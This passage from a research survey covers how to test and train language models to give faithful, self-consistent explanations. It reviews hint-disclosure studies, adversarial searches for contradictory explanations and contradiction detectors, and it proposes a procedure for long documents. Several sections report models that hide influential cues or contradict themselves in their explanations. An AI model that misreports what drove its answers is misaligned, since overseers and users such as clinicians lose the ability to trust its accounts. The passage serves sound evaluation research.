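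*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) questions whether any of these tests measures faithfulness rather than only self-consistency, meaning that a model's outputs agree with one another. The tests compare answers with explanations but don't observe the computation that produced either, so a model could pass because it has learned which explanations usually go with which answers.

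That limits what a good score proves, but the tests are still useful for deciding whether to rely on a model. A hospital needs to know whether a diagnosis would change if a template line disappeared, and whether the explanation would have shown a doctor that the line mattered. Editing the document can answer both questions without revealing the model's mechanism. A failed test is stronger evidence than a passed one. If repeated runs show that the earlier fine changes the verdict but the explanations never mention it, the explanations omit something important, whatever happened inside the model.

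### Training models to name what influenced them

Three studies from 2026 use such tests to train models.

Cheah and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B by reinforcement learning. They rewarded explanations for mentioning an inserted word that had changed the answer, or for leaving out one that had not. The training data had equal numbers of both cases, so the models could not succeed by always or never mentioning the word. For inserted words, the correlation between a word's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. The paper also reports results for hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", but it gives the same pair of scores for two different training methods, so at least one pair may be a mistake.

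Simpler training taught the models to answer yes or no when asked whether a word had changed their answer. They became fairly good at this, but their explanations still did not mention the word, so detecting an influence and disclosing it seem to be separate skills.

The researchers identified the influential words before training and didn't update these labels as the models changed. They also didn't measure whether the models became worse at the tasks. Explanations became shorter, especially when the model left out the inserted word. Shorter explanations lower the risk of a false mention, but they would be a drawback for someone who wants several paragraphs of reasons.

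Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested whether models' responses disclose when they relied on information supplied with a question. The main test used short trivia questions with a user's suggested answer. Each response had to end with a line stating what information it relied on, if any. The researchers then ran each question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer originally but at most once in those four runs.

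Eleven leading models did poorly, with balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on influential and non-influential suggestions) between 0.50, which is chance, and 0.66. Nine of them acknowledged only 1–31% of influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71%, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference.

Zhou and colleagues then trained open models on their own responses with only the final line corrected. On the same questions, balanced accuracy rose from 0.53 to 0.79 for Qwen3-8B, from 0.69 to 0.81 for Qwen3-14B, and from 0.53 to 0.80 for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Training Qwen3-8B to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning didn't have this effect. On a smaller test set, a model trained this way scored 0.74 in its reasoning but only 0.50 in the final answer, which is the part a user reads.

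Some of the results are relevant to longer documents. Training on several kinds of information raised Qwen3-8B's score on passages written to argue for a wrong answer from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84. When the prompt contained two conflicting pieces of information, the trained models scored only 0.75 to 0.79, mostly because they failed to credit the piece that had influenced them. A hospital record can contain dozens of such conflicts. Training on user suggestions alone made Qwen3-8B worse at crediting other sources. Its score for the output of software tools fell from 0.72 to 0.53.

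Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded reasoning that helped a second model predict the first model's answers to altered questions. This training raised the second model's score by 35 points at detecting the influence of planted cues, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favors one answer, but raised its accuracy by only 2 points on more general changes to the questions. The improvement also didn't carry over to cues against an answer. These results suggest that training a model to disclose a known type of influence is much easier than training it to explain its decisions in general.

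All three studies trained on short texts, mainly sentence pairs and benchmark questions. To do the same with long documents, a developer would have to measure which facts influence the model in each document, and repeat the measurements as training changes the model. At 410 runs per document, one round of labeling for 2,000 documents of 5,000 tokens each would take 820,000 runs and about 4.1 billion input tokens. It would make sense to train on planted facts first, then test the model on kinds of edits not seen in training.

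## Checking that explanations do not contradict themselves or each other

Suppose a model explains its verdict on the invented derailment twice. According to the first explanation, the maintenance company skipped its April inspection, but according to the second, it inspected the track on April 12. An evaluator can tell that at least one explanation is wrong without a reference explanation or the accident report. Such contradictions are hard to find, however, because two explanations of several paragraphs contain many statements, and most differences between them are harmless.

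### Searching for inputs that produce contradictions

In *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) designed an attack that searches for inputs on which a model contradicts itself. It keeps one part of the input fixed as the context and varies the rest. For the sentence pairs in e-SNLI, it fixes the premise and varies the hypothesis.

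1. Train a reverse model, which receives a premise and an explanation and generates a hypothesis that could have led to that explanation.
2. Run the model under test on an ordinary pair and record its explanation.
3. Use fixed rules to write a list of statements that contradict the explanation.
4. Give each of these statements to the reverse model, along with the original premise, to get a new hypothesis.
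5. Run the model under test on the premise and the new hypothesis.
6. Compare the new explanation with the list from step 3. An exact match counts as a contradiction.

The rules in step 3 either delete a "not" or move the content of an explanation into a template for another label. For example, "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" follows a common template for contradictory pairs. Moving its content into the template for entailment gives "Eat implies sleep". The grammar is poor, but the reverse model could usually generate a sensible hypothesis.

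In one case, the premise describes a man in a red jacket snowboarding in midair. The model predicted entailment for the hypothesis that a guy is outside in the snow, with the explanation "Snowboarding is done outside." It predicted contradiction for the hypothesis "The guy is outside", with the explanation "Snowboarding is not done outside."

The attack was tested on the e-SNLI system with attention that chose the label from the explanation alone. From 9,824 test pairs, it found 1,044 pairs of contradictory explanations, or 540 without duplicates. The researchers read 100 of these and judged 82% of the new hypotheses realistic. Applied to all 540, that rate gives about 443 contradictions, which they report as a success rate of 4.51%. The real number is probably higher, because contradictions in slightly different words weren't counted. The researchers also looked for contradictions by hand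 in three experiments and found none, so a small manual check may miss the problem.

*KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!* (Jang, Majumder and colleagues, 2023) made the attack faster with ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge and word relations. Its rules add or remove a negation, replace an adjective or adverb with its opposite, or replace the last noun with an unrelated one. On WT5-base, a model with 220 million parameters, the new attack found contradictions for 12.88% of the e-SNLI test pairs in 40 minutes, compared with 2.19% in ten days for the original attack.

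They also found that better explanations weren't always more consistent. On the common-sense questions of CoS-E, human raters scored WT5-base's explanations 0.55 out of 1, compared with 0.43 for an older model, CAGE. But the attack succeeded on 0.95% of questions for WT5-base and 0.42% for CAGE. Those rates match 9 and 4 questions out of 950, so the difference may be chance. On e-SNLI, the model with the better explanations also had far fewer contradictions. This is weak evidence that better explanations can be less consistent, but it is enough reason to measure quality and consistency separately.

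Adding related facts from ConceptNet to the input reduced the success rate on every model, though only from 12.88% to 11.45% for WT5-base on e-SNLI.

An evaluator can also question the model about its explanation. *Cross-Examiner* (Villa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that extracts short facts from a question and the model's explanation, combines them into yes-or-no questions, and predicts how the model would answer if it were consistent. In one example, a guest at a charity dinner donates items for an auction and another hands out flyers. When asked who was giving, the model chose the second guest, but its explanation was that the first guest was giving items.

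One weakness of the method is that the program can't detect when a model's explanation doesn't fit its answer. That happened in this case, so the program's expected answers contradicted each other. The expected answer was "yes" to whether donating the items implied giving them, but "no" to whether donating items is giving.

The program was tested on only 20 explanations. With its best version, 45% of the follow-up questions got top marks from at least two of three raters, and 30% of attempts failed to produce a usable question and expected answer. Questions were better for explanations with more sentences, which is promising for long explanations, but the longest one tested had only four sentences. The ratings measured the quality of the questions, not how often the model contradicted itself.

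### Why the attacks fail on long documents

Jang and colleagues did not test their attack on long texts because they knew of no long-text dataset with written explanations. Several steps of the attack would fail on long texts.

The rules for writing contradictory statements depend on the explanation being short. Explanations in e-SNLI follow templates so closely that Camburu and colleagues discarded only 2.6% of the test pairs for lack of a suitable rule. An explanation of several paragraphs fits no template, and deleting one "not" from it usually produces a text that contradicts itself, because the other paragraphs still depend on the original statement.

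The reverse model is a bigger obstacle. It had to generate only one sentence, and it reproduced the original hypothesis exactly for 32.78% of the test pairs. For the derailment, it would have to generate a coherent report of thousands of words that leads the model to a particular explanation. Current models can write such a report, but it would describe a different accident. One explanation can cite an inspection and another the lack of one without contradiction if they are about different reports.

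Exact matching also stops working, because a model will almost never generate the same 600 words that a rule produced. The evaluator needs a judge that compares meanings and can distinguish explanations that contradict each other from those that merely give different reasons.

### Contradictions and different choices of reasons

*CLASH* (Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026) searches for contradictions in collections of workplace policies, and its definition of a contradiction is useful for explanations too. Two clauses contradict each other if some situation falls under both and no course of action can satisfy both. So a leave policy for faculty doesn't contradict a stricter one for temporary staff if no employee is subject to both.

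Two statements in explanations contradict each other if they are about the same thing, at the same time and in the same sense, and cannot both be true. Here are four pairs from explanations of the derailment:

| First explanation | Second explanation | Relationship |
|---|---|---|
| The company skipped its April inspection. | The company inspected the track on April 12. | Contradiction about a fact |
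| The company skipped its April inspection. | Cracks of this kind usually grow for months. | Different choice of reasons |
| The flood made no difference to the verdict. | Without the flood, the verdict would have been different. | Contradiction about the importance of a fact |
| Nobody inspected the track in April. | A contractor inspected the signals in April. | No contradiction, since the objects differ |

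When a document contains several good reasons for a prediction, explanations often use different ones, and two valid explanations may share none. An evaluator who counts this as inconsistency will penalize a model because the document contains a lot of evidence.

Explanations that give different reasons contradict each other when one overstates how much its reasons matter. For example, an explanation that cites the terms of the contract is compatible with "The company was at fault because it skipped the April inspection" but contradicts "The skipped inspection was the only reason". The judge should therefore see words such as "only", "mainly" and "decisive", which might be lost if an explanation is carelessly split into claims.

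Evaluators should still record how often the reasons change. If a model cites the flood in three of ten explanations of the same report, a reader who sees only one may misjudge what matters. Removal tests can then show whether the flood affects the prediction.

### Opposite claims about the same novel

A consistency test can keep a long document fixed and vary the question. NoCha allows this because it pairs a true claim with a false one about the same novel, and a model checks each claim separately against the book. The dataset provides both claims, so the evaluator doesn't need a reverse model.

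Karpinska and colleagues give two examples in which the justifications contradict each other. One pair of claims concerns a mystery whose narrator drops hints about how the first victim will die. The model correctly identified such hints when it checked the true claim, but stated that there were none when it checked the false one. In the other pair, a character named Nuna receives a key from a wooden chest. The model rejected the true claim, and its justification was that the key had not been in the chest, but it accepted that the key had been there when it checked the false claim.

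The published counts also show how often the labels conflicted:

| Labels for the two claims | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 344 | 463 |
| Both claims called true | 134 | 307 |
| Both claims called false | 124 | 143 |
| Both wrong | 15 | 24 |
| Total pairs | 617 | 937 |

Calling both claims true is a contradiction regardless of the justifications. GPT-4o did this in 22% of pairs and Claude 3 Opus in 33%. Calling both false is harder to interpret because the claims share details. Rejecting both claims about the key is consistent with the key never having been in the chest. In that example, only the justifications showed that the model had treated the same detail as false in one answer and true in the other.

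Both models date from 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current models, but the test is easy to reuse. For an accident report, the evaluator could ask separately whether the company carried out its April inspection and whether the company skipped that inspection. Short questions can produce the same failure. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?*, cite a model that answered "yes" when asked whether one film came out after another, and "yes" again when the films were swapped.

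### A procedure for long documents

Many tasks have only one question per document. For these, the evaluator can edit the document in ways that should not change the label and compare the explanations from before and after the edit. The word-insertion test does the reverse and looks for edits that do change the label.

1. **Make three edited versions.** Paraphrase several sections in the first. In the second, change the order of sections that don't depend on one another. In the third, add irrelevant text, such as an annex on the station's café.
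2. **Check the edits.** A paraphrase can lose an exception, and a new order can make "the following month" refer to the wrong month. A person should compare the changed passages with the originals.
3. **Collect five explanations.** Run the original document twice and each edited version once. The two runs on the original show how much the explanations vary without any edit.
4. **Set aside runs in which the label changed.** Report their share separately. An explanation of a different verdict naturally contains different statements.
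5. **Split the explanations into statements,** and keep a link from each statement to its paragraph.
6. **Group the statements by subject,** such as the April inspection, the contract or the flood, and pair only statements in the same group.
7. **Judge each pair in context.** The judge should see the surrounding paragraph of each explanation and choose between contradiction, different reasons, same statement and unclear.
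8. **Have a person read the reported contradictions** and check them against the document.

Label changes in step 4 may be common. Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026), in *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, graded edits to short questions from 0 (too weak to affect the reasoning) to 3 (clearly supports another answer). Even at grade 0, four small models often changed their answers in more than 20% of cases. The models are old, and an edit to a short question may have more effect than the same edit to a long report.

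They also compared ways to measure the strength of an edit. A common embedding-based similarity score had almost no correlation with human grades (−0.10), while a judge model's grades correlated strongly with them (0.89). An evaluator who wants to automate part of step 2 should therefore use a judge model that sees the question and the reasoning.

Grouping matters because the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of statements. Two explanations with 30 statements each form 60 × 59 / 2 = 1,770 pairs, of which 435 are within each explanation and 900 are between the two. If a judge wrongly reports a contradiction in 1% of consistent pairs, it will raise about 18 false alarms.

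| | 60 statements | 150 statements |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 2 | 5 |
| All pairs | 1,770 | 11,175 |
| False alarms at 1% | 18 | 112 |
| Pairs after grouping into ten equal subjects | 150 | 1,050 |
| False alarms at 1% after grouping | 1.5 | 10.5 |

The last row is optimistic because a judge is more likely to confuse two statements on the same subject than two unrelated ones. At 5%, the 150 pairs would produce 7.5 false alarms, fewer than half as many as the full set would at 1%.

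The policy study used the same approach on a larger scale. One collection had 1,755 clauses, which form about 1.5 million pairs. Sami and colleagues kept the 25 closest matches for each clause, which left about 31,000 pairs. To find matches, they had a model write a clause that contradicted the original, then searched for text similar to both clauses. This resembles step 3 of the original attack, except that the invented contradiction only guides the search and does not need to match anything exactly.

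Context improved both the search for contradictory pairs and the judging of them. When each clause came with a sentence explaining what it was about, the search found 98% of the contradictory pairs, up from 74%. Showing the judge the text around each clause reduced false alarms from 29 to 5, because the exception to a general rule often appears in the next sentence. The full system reached F1 scores from 0.84 to 0.92, compared with at most 0.34 for a model prompted with whole documents. The researchers wrote many of the contradictions themselves, but the system also found five real ones in the rules of a university and a federal agency.

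Checking statements in pairs misses some contradictions. Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025), in *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*, give an example of three statements: a family always vacations somewhere tropical in winter, goes skiing every winter, and takes only one vacation a year. Any two of these can be true, but not all three. Sixty statements form 34,220 groups of three, so checking every group is rarely practical. The evaluator can instead give the judge all the statements on one subject and ask whether they can all be true together.

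### How often programs and people miss contradictions

ConStory-Checker, from *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), works much like the procedure above. A language model extracts passages that might conflict, compares them in pairs, and quotes both passages for each contradiction it reports. In a test on 200 stories with 1,000 planted errors, it found 55.0% of the errors, and 88.4% of its reports were correct.

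Two professional writers did much worse. They found 17.1% of the errors according to the paper's text, but 13.9% on average according to its results table. They probably didn't have enough time. They earned $1 per story and finished all 200 within two days, but reading them all at 250 words a minute would take 72 hours if the stories were as long as the same model's other stories (5,424 words on average). The low figure therefore doesn't show how well careful readers can find errors.

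Experts also miss some contradictions. Gokul and colleagues gave two experts 140 sets of documents, each meant to contain a contradiction. The experts found 84 of the 100 contradictions that involved one or two documents, and the researchers confirmed that the other 16 were real. Of the 40 that depended on three documents, the experts found only 17. Some of these three-document cases may not have been contradictions. In one published example, two of the three documents are identical, and the third doesn't clearly conflict with them.

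For shorter texts, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, used ContraDoc, which has 449 documents with a contradiction and 442 without. The documents average about 37 sentences, similar to an explanation of several paragraphs. When they asked GPT-4o only whether a document contradicted itself, it flagged 76.3% of the inconsistent documents and 39.9% of the consistent ones. When they also asked it to review its answer, the figures fell to 67.0% and 14.4%.

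If contradictions are rare, neither version would be useful without further checks. Suppose 50 of 1,000 explanations contradict themselves. The single question would flag 38 of the 50, along with 379 consistent explanations. With the review, GPT-4o would flag about 34 of the 50 and 137 consistent ones, so four in five warnings would still be false. GPT-4o also quoted the contradictory sentence in only about half of the inconsistent documents. An evaluator should count a warning only if the model quotes both statements.

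Contradictions within a single explanation may be rare. ConStory-Checker found 0.52 errors per 10,000 words in stories by Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025. At that rate, about one in 32 explanations of 600 words would contain an error. This is a rough estimate, because stories differ from explanations and the checker misses almost half of the errors. Still, it suggests that checks should focus mostly on comparing separate explanations, since a model writes the second without the first in its context.

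Almost all these error rates come from planted contradictions, which may be easier to find than real ones. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a language model inserted contradictions into research papers, and raters judged that 34% of a sample of these contradictions didn't fit the neighboring sentences. Every review system in the study performed worse on real mistakes. An evaluator should therefore test a judge on contradictions that people found in real model output before trusting it on explanations.

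A program can compare thousands of pairs of passages and select some for people to check, so that each person only has to judge two short passages side by side. *LegalWiz* (2025) does this for long legal documents. Annotators agreed on 96% of cases within one document and 95% of cases between two documents.

### What a contradiction proves

When two explanations of the same document contradict each other about a fact, at least one of them is wrong, but neither is necessarily unfaithful. In an example from Camburu and colleagues, a model answers two questions about one image and explains one answer by saying that there is a dog and the other by saying that there is no dog. The model may have detected the dog only while processing the first question. Both explanations would then be faithful, and the error would be in how the model processed the image the second time. Alternatively, the model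 may have made both decisions soundly but explained one of them unfaithfully.

More tests can help distinguish these cases. If one explanation of the derailment mentions an April inspection and another denies there was one, the evaluator can edit the inspection log and run the model again. If such edits never change the verdict, the inspection probably didn't affect it in either original run, and both explanations misreport the inspection's role. If the edits do change the verdict, the model may have misread the log in one of the original runs.

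A contradiction between a model's visible reasoning and its final explanation is stronger evidence of unfaithfulness than a contradiction between separate runs. The model could have read the question differently in separate runs, but it can't have done so here because both texts come from the same run. Yang and colleagues show a small model whose reasoning indicates that it guessed, while its explanation argues for the chosen option.

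Two explanations can appear to contradict each other when the document records a change over time. If doctors stopped a drug during a hospital stay, one explanation may say that the patient takes the drug and another that the patient doesn't. The evaluator should add the date to each statement before judging whether they conflict. If both explanations omit the date, they are incomplete, and at least one may mislead a reader about the patient's current treatment.

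Finding no contradictions proves much less than finding some. A model that misreads "no ankle swelling" as ankle swelling in every run will be consistent but wrong. Le and colleagues point out that a model's explanation can also be self-consistent without describing how the model reached its answer. For the invented heart-failure patient, a model could cite the ejection fraction in all five explanations but rely on the template line "daily weights" each time. Paraphrasing or reordering the note wouldn't reveal this if the template line stayed in it.

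Vague explanations also pass consistency tests easily. "The company did not meet its obligations" will rarely contradict anything, whereas an explanation with dates and names could do so in many places. Evaluators should report both the number of contradictions per 100 pairs on the same subject and the number of specific facts in each explanation. Otherwise, a developer could improve a model's score by training it to leave out details that readers need.
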